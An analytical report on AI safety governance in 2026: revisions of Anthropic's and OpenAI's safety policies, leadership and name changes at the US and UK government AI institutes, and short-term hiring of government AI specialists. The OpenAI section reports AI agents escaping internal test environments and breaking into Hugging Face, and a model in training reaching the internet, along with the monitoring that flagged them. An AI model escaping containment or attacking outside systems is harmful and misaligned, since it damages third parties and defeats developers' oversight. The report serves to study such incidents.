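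Anthropic's willingness to pause in November 2026 is the best evidence against the view that it dropped the pledge in order never to pause. It is weaker evidence that the pledge was unnecessary. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic was willing when its closest rival had also been pausing work. A requirement would matter most when Anthropic was unwilling, and the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

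### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, but its framework focused on what had to be in place before a release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

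In February 2026, OpenAI rated a model "High" for hacking ability for the first time, and safety experts claimed that it had ignored its own rule by failing to add safeguards against a model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the rule required them only when hacking ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which this model had not shown. The agents in the July attack reportedly worked on their own for days, so Fortune (2026) concluded that they seemed to require the safeguards even under OpenAI's reading. A company can narrow a policy by reinterpreting it, which leaves outsiders no new version to compare with the old one.

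On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, and that the attack was not the only reason for the rewrite. It had also paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for the most capable training runs, which The Next Web estimated would take about 20 percent more computing power.

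There is some evidence that the new monitoring works. OpenAI replayed the recorded July attack through the system, which raised an alarm about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That test was easy because the engineers knew what the attack looked like. A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet through a network fault. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the model had still escaped, two months after the first escape. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家.

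OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the resulting rules. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environments, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. These rules are stricter than the old ones and cover the stage at which the July attack happened.

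OpenAI's new practices are scattered over several posts. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was working on a framework to codify them, but by the end of November it had apparently not published a replacement for the 2025 text. The November post says only that the internal advisory group and the board committee "may" review decisions. Until there is a single document, new staff will have to ask colleagues which rules apply, and OpenAI has recently reorganised the Preparedness team's work.

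### How to judge a revision

A revision to a safety policy can record what a company has learned from tests and accidents, but it can also remove a promise just as it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic recognises this danger and says it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

Published reasons are more useful when somebody can check them. An outside reviewer could ask Anthropic's evaluators whether the three-month schedule had rushed them, and METR was able to study what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Nobody could check in February 2026 whether one company pausing alone would make the world less safe, because no company had tried it under those conditions. The argument may still be right, and a company that waited for proof might find out too late, but it deserves less trust than a reason based on a test or an accident.

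Old versions of a policy let readers see what was removed. Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online, along with marked-up comparisons for most of the minor revisions. It does not list a comparison for version 3.0, though one would be mostly crossed-out text. The changelog entry for version 2.0 runs to more than a page, while the one for 3.0 has two sentences and a link to a post. Anthropic documents its safety goals better. It was three months early in meeting a goal for finding weaknesses in its own filters, and it moved that goal to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* with the original wording and target date, so anyone can check that it had not quietly changed the goal.

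Timing is the most suggestive check on a company's motives and the easiest to misread. A company that loosens a rule shortly before it would bind looks as if it is avoiding the rule, but companies also learn most about a threshold when they get close to it, so honest revisions will cluster there too. It helps to check whether the rule became stricter or looser. OpenAI's new rules came after an accident and made its work slower and more expensive, which is hard to explain as an escape from a commitment. Version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's most important rule when the company was struggling to rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's narrower definition of July 2026 also looked convenient, but the company gained little from it because it declared the threshold met four months later.

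The last thing to check is who approved the revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Oddly, the board can rewrite the entire policy without the Trust's consent, but the Trust must approve any Risk Report that justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also appear able to revise their policies without an outsider's consent.

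Version 3.0 does well on openness and poorly on timing and direction. Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so the collective action problem was as foreseeable when it made the pledge as when it dropped it. Anthropic may have hoped at first that rivals would copy the pledge or that governments would impose it on everyone, and learned by 2026 that they had not. If so, it learned about its competitors and governments, not about how dangerous its models were.

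## Changes of leader, name and department at government AI institutes

A company that changes its safety policy chooses which of its reasons to publish, so it helps if somebody outside the company tests the same models. In 2023 the American and British governments founded institutes to do this. Each government has since changed its institute's name and head, and Britain has abolished the department its institute belonged to.

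| Date | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Begins as the AI Safety Institute | A government taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| February 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly becomes first director | |
| February 2025 | Kelly leaves | New name: AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | New name: CAISI | |
| Autumn 2025 | | Adam Beaumont succeeds Oliver Ilott, the founding director |
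| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves after four days; Chris Fall succeeds him | |
| June 2026 | Officials tell it to stop publishing evaluations | |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns; Arvind Raman becomes acting director | Moves to the Cabinet Office |
| August 2026 | | Henry de Zoete succeeds Beaumont |
| Autumn 2026 | New name: CAISSI; the White House plans to take in three senior officials | |

Staff at both institutes kept testing models through most of these changes. The harm a change did depended on whether it affected the people who run the tests or the people who decide what to do with the results.

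### The American institute before April 2026

The American institute began under President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported. She left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Donald Trump took office. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and his plans for the institute were unclear.

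It is also unclear who ran the institute for the next fourteen months. NIST (2026) listed the institute's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, to give the introduction when it presented its AI work in March 2026.

An official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security that the institute tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the leaders of the Commerce Department were indecisive. Results that arrive months late are of limited use in this field. The account is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the testers could still do their job and that the delay came from above them.

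On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped "safety" and quoted Lutnick's promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though he also said CAISI would ensure that commercial AI remained secure. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

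Carvao was right about the priorities. NIST's presentation of March 2026 lists five areas of focus for CAISI. Two are about promoting AI adoption at home and abroad, one is about tracking competition with China, and two are about keeping American AI secure. None is devoted to finding out whether American models are dangerous. Yet CAISI kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes its test of another Chinese model that November. A new president would probably have changed the priorities under the old name too, so it is hard to attribute any of this to the renaming.

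### Three heads in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. MeriTalk relays a *Washington Post* report that the White House had him removed once it realised where he had worked. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic and had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts.

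Burns had been at the institute for four days, too short a time to learn much that it would lose when he left. But he knew how a frontier AI company works, which few career officials do. His removal may also deter other candidates. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at one of a few companies, and nobody can be sure which company the White House will have a dispute with next.

His successor, Chris Fall, had a long career in government science. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists posts at the Office of Naval Research, the White House and the Department of Energy, and three years at MITRE, a research organisation. If Lewis's findings on federal managers apply here, this career is a poor substitute for experience in the institute.

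Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary. However, in a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. If the department had planned the handover, it is odd that no successor was ready.

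Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had been running all of NIST for only twenty days, became acting director. The Commerce Department said it expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Almost sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that there was still no permanent director.

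### When the evaluations stopped

Sources disagree on whether CAISI's public evaluations ended in June 2026, while Fall was director, or in August, after he left.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. He directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. Companies could give the government access to their models up to 30 days before a wider release. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

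That report, published on 9 June, said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The *Journal* expected CAISI to continue its evaluations internally. On 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

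But CAISI published at least two more evaluations, both of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report, is dated 8 July, and NIST released its findings on 17 July in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. No later evaluation seems to have appeared. In late November, the newest item on CAISI's own NIST page was still the one on GLM-5.2.

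Officials ordered the halt in early June, but the last new evaluation came out on 23 July. The August date probably comes from Khanna's letter of 13 August. He asked why officials had blocked CAISI's assessment reports, but his main concern was that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration had told it to study in its own AI Action Plan. ABC News overlooks Budd's June letter when it writes that Congress started asking about the missing reports in August.

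The administration has not explained why the two July reports were released despite the order. The order may have been aimed mainly at evaluations of American models, which their makers share in confidence. Both reports also contained findings that the administration would not have minded. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with an American model released six months earlier, and Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the best American models.

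One argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on what a model does well could help an attacker choose which model to use. The *Journal* linked the halt to growing worry that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Agencies with access can still use classified results. But published reports are an unusually durable form of institutional memory, because anyone can find them after the people who wrote them have left. To use internal results, a successor has to know they exist and have permission to see them.

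### CAISSI and the White House

At the end of September 2026, after a lunch with technology executives, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order as also forbidding the executive branch to "acknowledge the usage" of the older term wherever it can avoid doing so. By 12 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

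The work described on its website hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Two other duties, working with other agencies and representing American interests abroad, are copied almost word for word from the Commerce Department's statement of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name mainly causes confusion. Nobody has built superintelligence as researchers use the word, so a newcomer could reasonably think that CAISSI sets standards for something that does not exist.

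The reported changes in supervision are more serious. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a story in *The Information* that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute.

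In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal and that staff had only recently been asked to report there. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more prominence and money. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing. In an office of this size, three senior people hold a large part of the institutional memory.

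Moving them would also tie that knowledge more closely to one presidency. A new president usually replaces most White House staff, whereas a civil servant at NIST can stay through several administrations. If the three officials leave government in January 2029, CAISSI's remaining staff may already have worked without them for two years, and would have to explain the institute to a new White House on their own. The three officials' names are not public, so it is unclear whether they are career staff with a post to return to.

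### What the American institute kept

CAISI's agreements with companies outlasted its first renaming and its first director. In May 2026, NIST (2026) described expanded agreements under which developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

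Later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal does not cancel the agreements, and no company is reported to have withdrawn. But the public can no longer easily check what the companies agreed to, and neither can new employees elsewhere in government, who may well look at a website before they know whom to call.

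CAISI's way of comparing models survived as well. It draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so that models can be compared even if they did not all attempt the same tasks. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

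A scale like this becomes more valuable the longer an institute keeps it, because each new model adds to a series that goes back years. The scale also depends on institutional memory, and CAISI still had enough of it in July 2026. The Kimi K3 assessment placed the model on the existing scale, referred readers to earlier reports for the method, and warned that the estimate was less certain than usual because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

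CAISI and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and got to step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models 28.5. The two institutes published these results a week after Kimi K3's release, three days after Fall resigned and one day after the British government announced that UK AISI would move. The timing makes this a good test of whether technical teams can work through an upheaval above them, though a few weeks of turmoil may be too short to do much harm.

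The institutes' international network has lasted too. Its members still publish joint advice on how to evaluate models, now as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Name changes have made its history slightly harder to follow. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, more than six months before the name CAISI existed.

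It is harder to establish whether the American institute kept its senior researchers. ABC News mentions departures but gives no names or numbers. Published work shows that enough people who understood the methods were there in July. Without new evaluations, outsiders have lost the easiest way to notice if those people leave.

### The British institute

The UK's Foundation Model Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, four months before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute.

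Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, left the post in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he had been promoted to interim director general for AI in the same department, so his successor could presumably still consult him. His successor, Adam Beaumont, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Around the same time, the prime minister made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, his adviser on AI, so she had to divide her time between the two roles. A reshuffle also brought in a new secretary of state and a new minister responsible for the institute, so Beaumont and both ministers started their jobs within a few months of each other.

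On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would divide up the science department's responsibilities. The official reason, given in Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), is that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments where they can do the most for growth. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use AI. A new AI taskforce would support the prime minister.

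Most of this reasoning is about growth and the use of AI in public services. The government did not say that the move would improve model testing, or that anything had been wrong with the existing testing. An institute close to the prime minister may get its warnings heard more easily, but it will also sit beside officials whose job is to speed up the use of AI and who may not welcome those warnings.

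The move probably did the most harm to the institute's relationships with other officials. The people who worked on AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office with the institute, so those relationships could continue. But online safety went to the culture department, and much of the work on science and innovation went to the business department. A tester with a question about harmful content could once ask a colleague in the same department, but now has to ask someone in another department, which has its own ministers and priorities. She can still do so, but she has to know whom to ask, and that person may have changed jobs in the reorganisation.

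In August Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and longtime government adviser, became the institute's third director. He replaced Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ after about eleven months. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* says that de Zoete played a key role in setting up the institute. He should therefore know why it works as it does, though not what its staff have learned in the three years since then.

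Nate Burnikell, who was promoted to chief strategy officer in the month that the director changed, is one of the people with the longest memory of the institute. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety at the original taskforce and has held several senior posts at the institute since. In the last of them he set its research strategy and led its technical research and evaluation teams. UKTN presents him as another arrival and says that he had most recently worked with the science department, which is misleading because the institute was part of that department.

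The institute's published work also shows continuity. In a July report on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model and compared the results with those from similar internal tests in 2025. This comparison was possible only because someone had kept the old results and knew that the tests were similar enough.

### Leaders, names and parent bodies

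American testers took about a week each to evaluate DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. The DeepSeek-R1 results went unpublished for months in 2025, but the Kimi K3 results came out almost immediately in July 2026, even though the director had just resigned. A vacancy therefore does not by itself delay results if the people above the director want them published. The comparison is imperfect because the Kimi K3 evaluation was done jointly with the British, who may have pressed for a quick release.

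A permanent director is more useful for things that take months of argument to win, such as a budget or a role in new programmes. In early July, while Fall was still in post, the White House started Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across the government, and left CAISI out, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* observed. A director ten weeks into the job, whose own department regards him as temporary, may have little more influence than no director at all. The British institute also had an interim director for most of a year, but his predecessor held a senior post in the same department and his successor already knew the institute's origins.

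The new names did little harm in themselves. They made old documents harder to find, and staff and companies learned from the first American one what the new administration cared about, which they would soon have learned anyway. A renaming can even protect an institute if it lets a new government claim its predecessor's institute as its own. That may have helped CAISI in 2025, when Trump had revoked the order behind it and could have closed it, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

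Moving an institute to a new parent body can do more damage. Britain moved its whole institute, along with some of the officials it worked with most. The American plan would move three leaders and leave the others at NIST, which would separate those who know what the White House wants from those who know the test results. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making the American institute a permanent part of NIST.

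The most damaging American change happened while CAISI still had the same parent, name and director. In April, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the institute, and by June one of them had helped to stop its public reports. Retaining every member of staff would not have helped, because they still knew how to test but had lost permission to publish.

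## Short appointments and dismissals of government AI specialists

Someone who can test a frontier AI model can usually earn much more at an AI company than in government. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Few people will accept such a pay cut for a whole career, but more will for two years, so governments hire many of their AI specialists for short terms. In the United States, many specialists left even sooner than planned because recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss.

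### Why governments offer short terms

Civil service pay scales were not designed for people with offers from AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's job notice *Cyber Security researcher* lists a base salary of £35,720 to £68,770, depending on seniority. The institute adds a "technical talent allowance", which at the highest level is £76,230 and more than doubles the base salary. The allowance lets the institute pay its specialists more without raising everyone else's pay, but their total pay is still far below what the richest companies offer.

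Short contracts require less commitment from the people who take them. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, advertised for senior software engineers on fixed terms of 18 to 24 months. Civil servants could come on loan from their departments. The institute also offered to explore secondments for applicants who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules. These applicants would work for the institute while another organisation employed them.

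American agencies have a longer history of hiring people for short terms. The US Digital Service began in 2014, after the failed launch of the government's health insurance website, and brought technologists from private companies into government for a couple of years each. The Trump administration renamed it the US DOGE Service and is using it as a model for further hiring, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). Officials there argue that people will join for a short, difficult project that helps both the public and their careers.

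| Post | Length of stay |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, senior software engineer (2024) | Fixed term of 18 to 24 months |
| UK AISI, cyber security researcher (2025 or later) | At least 24 months |
| UK AISI, Chief Research Officer (2026) | At least one year expected |
| EU AI Office, contract agents | At most six years |
| US DOGE Service | Two years, usually renewable for two more |
| US Tech Force | Two years |
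| US Presidential Innovation Fellows | One year |

Some of these figures are minimums and others are maximums. An Army tour in Vietnam ended on a known date, while UK AISI asks applicants for its cyber security job to stay for at least two years. In 2024 it asked software engineers for only 12 months. The jobs differ, but the institute may have decided that a year was too short. It asks less of its Chief Research Officer, even though that person leads the institute with the director and earns at least £230,000. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* sets an expected minimum of one year, which binds neither side.

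The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, employs technical specialists as contract agents. EU staff rules limit them to six years in one institution. Six years is long enough to see several generations of models, but the most experienced specialists have to leave regardless of performance.

### Why the newest staff were the easiest to dismiss

New US government employees usually serve a probationary period of a year or two, during which an agency can dismiss them with far less procedure than it needs later. This lets managers correct hiring mistakes, but it also means that a government in a hurry to cut staff will start with its newest people, including those who were good hires.

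A young, growing office is therefore much more exposed to dismissals of probationary staff than an old one. If probation lasts a year and a fifth of an office's staff leave and are replaced in that time, 20 percent of its staff will be on probation at the end of the year. If the office also doubles in size, 60 percent will be. The US AI Safety Institute got its first director in February 2024, so most of the people it had hired from outside government were probably still on probation when the dismissals began a year later.

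Probationary dismissals remove the newest staff, whereas rotation in Vietnam sent home the soldiers who had been there longest. In a long-established office, this should do relatively little harm to institutional memory, because the people who know its history stay. But in AI, the newest staff may be the only ones who have worked with current models. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) found that about a quarter of federal job listings asking for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, and that many of the people hired through them were still on probation in February 2025.

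### The AI specialists Biden hired

In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to recruit more people with AI skills, an effort his administration called the National AI Talent Surge. In the *TIME* article *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, Bennett (2025) reported that the effort brought in more than 200 specialists and that the Trump administration had quickly pushed most of them out.

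Other sources put the number of recruits at 250, which is compatible with the count of more than 200. According to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025), the White House reported that figure in October 2024. Angelica Quirarte, who helped run the recruitment, told *TIME* that she had helped hire about 250 people in less than a year. Larger numbers include planned hires. The administration wanted to hire 500 more people by September 2025, which would explain the total of 750 that Brookings cites as a projection.

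Quirarte estimated that about 10 percent of her cohort, or roughly 25 people, were still in government in April 2025. If she was right, the cohort shrank to a tenth of its size in about three months. At a loss of 30 percent a year, that would take more than six years. Her estimate is the only one available, and she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so she could no longer check it. The White House did not answer *TIME*'s questions. But even if three times as many people had stayed as she thought, the government would have lost 70 percent of the cohort.

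Much of the loss came when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, dismissed recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed-term contracts. Others lost their jobs when DOGE took over the US Digital Service, or when Musk closed 18F, an office that built digital services for other agencies. Quirarte had meant to stay. She had worked for several administrations in California and considered changes of government healthy, but said that in Washington "you're operating out of fear".

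Most of the cohort's known work had little to do with catastrophic risk. Bennett describes people who used AI to shorten waits for Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans keep track of their medical care. Their dismissal was a serious loss for those services and left fewer officials who could explain AI to their agencies, but it does not show that the government lost 200 people who tested frontier models.

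It is easier to show that the departures wasted expertise. On 3 April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to recruit people with experience of building and running AI systems, and many of the people who had just left had that experience. A new president may reasonably want officials who share his aims, and Frazier considers the argument that removing cautious staff would speed up AI progress. He replies that the standards agency mostly carries out policies set by others. That is even more true of an engineer who shortens queues at Social Security.

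### Plans and dismissals at the standards agency

The number most often connected with the US AI Safety Institute, 497, refers to a plan to dismiss probationary employees across NIST, the institute's parent agency. On 19 February 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that up to about 500 people could lose their jobs, but that officials had not settled the final scope. Axios wrote the same day that the cuts meant the institute "is gutted".

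On 3 March, NIST fired 73 probationary employees, 15 percent of the number planned. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that were funding the American semiconductor industry, and none of the 73 were technical staff. An employee told the news site GovExec that two-thirds of the semiconductor staff had gone (Nextgov/FCW, *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees*, 2025). Neither report gives a figure for the AI Safety Institute.

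The institute's testers therefore seem to have kept their jobs through the dismissals of March 2025, which is consistent with the evaluations it published later that year. Frazier wrote before the cuts and at one point treated the threatened staff as 500 AI experts, although many of them worked on semiconductors. Some testers may have left because they spent two weeks expecting to be dismissed, but the reported plan is poor evidence of how much expertise the institute lost.

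### Technologists who left in 2025

Losses across the whole government were much larger. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* counts 19,519 employees in computing, data and telecommunications who left between 20 January and 31 December 2025. The net loss was 17,228, which implies that agencies hired about 2,300 people, or one for every eight or nine who left.

Formal layoffs removed only about 450 of them. That number probably excludes people whom agencies dismissed during probation, which is a separate procedure. Many others retired, resigned, or accepted an offer of pay until a later resignation date. The administration stresses that most departures were not layoffs, but many former employees say they resigned because managers threatened them with dismissal or made the workplace intolerable. This mix of departures damages institutional memory more than a round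 of probationary dismissals would, because retirees usually take decades of experience with them.

Nextgov/FCW links the departures to a stalled overhaul of a system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis and to slower modernisation of the tax authority's computers. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, replied that "disruption is not intrinsically a bad thing" and that no major systems had failed. The projects could have stalled or slowed without a major failure, because old systems can run for years after the people working to replace them have left.

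### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit 1,000 technologists, mostly at the start of their careers, for two-year terms. The first two lists of candidates sent to agencies contained 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, and a third added 163 people, including product managers. Bloomberg's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025) called the recruits AI experts, which overstated their expertise.

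By late May 2026, agencies had hired about 200 people through Tech Force, but only about ten had started work (FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*). About 60 were at work in June. In November, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel agency, said the number had reached about 500, half the goal for the first group (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). Five hundred recruits make up for about 3 percent of the net loss of technologists in 2025, and most are far less experienced than the people they replace.

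Kupor's agency says it will reach 1,000. Even if it does, the programme will have taken about a year to bring in half of its first group. Short contracts evidently do not make federal hiring quick. An official at the Department of Energy complained that hiring took too long even after Tech Force had found a candidate, and another official blamed the legal preference for military veterans.

Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes better government, told MeriTalk that agencies cannot improve much by relying on outsiders who come in for a short time. He said they should invest in employees who already know the programmes and how government works. In its report, the Partnership added that keeping the teams the administration had closed might have been cheaper than building a new one. Stier also feared that the administration would hire loyalists, though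 he offered no evidence that Tech Force has done so.

### How much work fits into two years

If everyone serves exactly two years and arrivals are evenly spread, average time in post is 12 months, twice the figure for the one-year tours in Vietnam. Part of each term goes on learning the job, and the post may stand empty while the next recruit waits for a background check. With a term of T months, s months of learning and v months of vacancy, the share of time in which the post has somebody fully productive in it is

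(T − s)/(T + v).

Suppose that learning the job takes three months and that the post stays vacant for six months between specialists. The post is then productive 50 percent of the time with one-year terms, 70 percent with two-year terms and 83 percent with four-year terms. The formula underestimates by ignoring the useful work newcomers do while they learn, and overestimates by assuming that nobody spends the last few months looking for another job. Still, going from one year to two gains more than going from two to four.

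Renewals help as well. If half of the recruits leave after two years and the other half stay for four, the average time in post is

(½ × 24²/2 + ½ × 48²/2)/(½ × 24 + ½ × 48) = 20 months.

An agency can thus get two-thirds of the benefit of four-year terms by persuading half its people to renew. Fellows in the US Digital Corps, an older two-year programme for young technologists, typically stay for about 2.5 years, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Celebrates Largest Graduating Class of U.S. Digital Corps Fellows*. Most therefore probably leave soon after their fellowship ends. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a member of the House of Representatives proposed in November 2026 to give such fellows a faster route to permanent jobs.

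Security vetting can take up more of a short British appointment than training does. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. However, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. A researcher who moves from California for a two-year post may therefore become eligible only as the post ends. Not every job needs vetting, so she can still do useful work, but probably not on the most sensitive findings.

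Colleagues also know that a short-term specialist will soon leave. Brookings warns that permanent officials who dislike a change can wait until the technologist behind it is gone. In Vietnam, the worry was that people on short tours would leave lasting problems to their successors. A specialist on a two-year contract may instead be keen to fix such a problem, but colleagues who oppose the fix can outlast her.

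However, many of these people would never have taken a permanent post, so without short appointments the government would not have had them at all. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls the job his favourite to date and credits the institute with sharpening the discussion of AI risk inside the British government. He left after about two years to return to California for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit for alignment research. A permanent contract would not have kept him, and he might never have joined if the government had insisted on one.

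Short terms make it easier for companies to influence government, because recruits expect to return to industry. Tech Force borrows some managers from technology companies, which give them unpaid leave and let them keep shares they have earned but not yet received. OpenAI and xAI are among the programme's partners, and FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that partners will help recruits find private jobs afterwards. This is mostly harmless for someone who updates a housing department's software, but it would be much harder to defend for someone who tests OpenAI's models.

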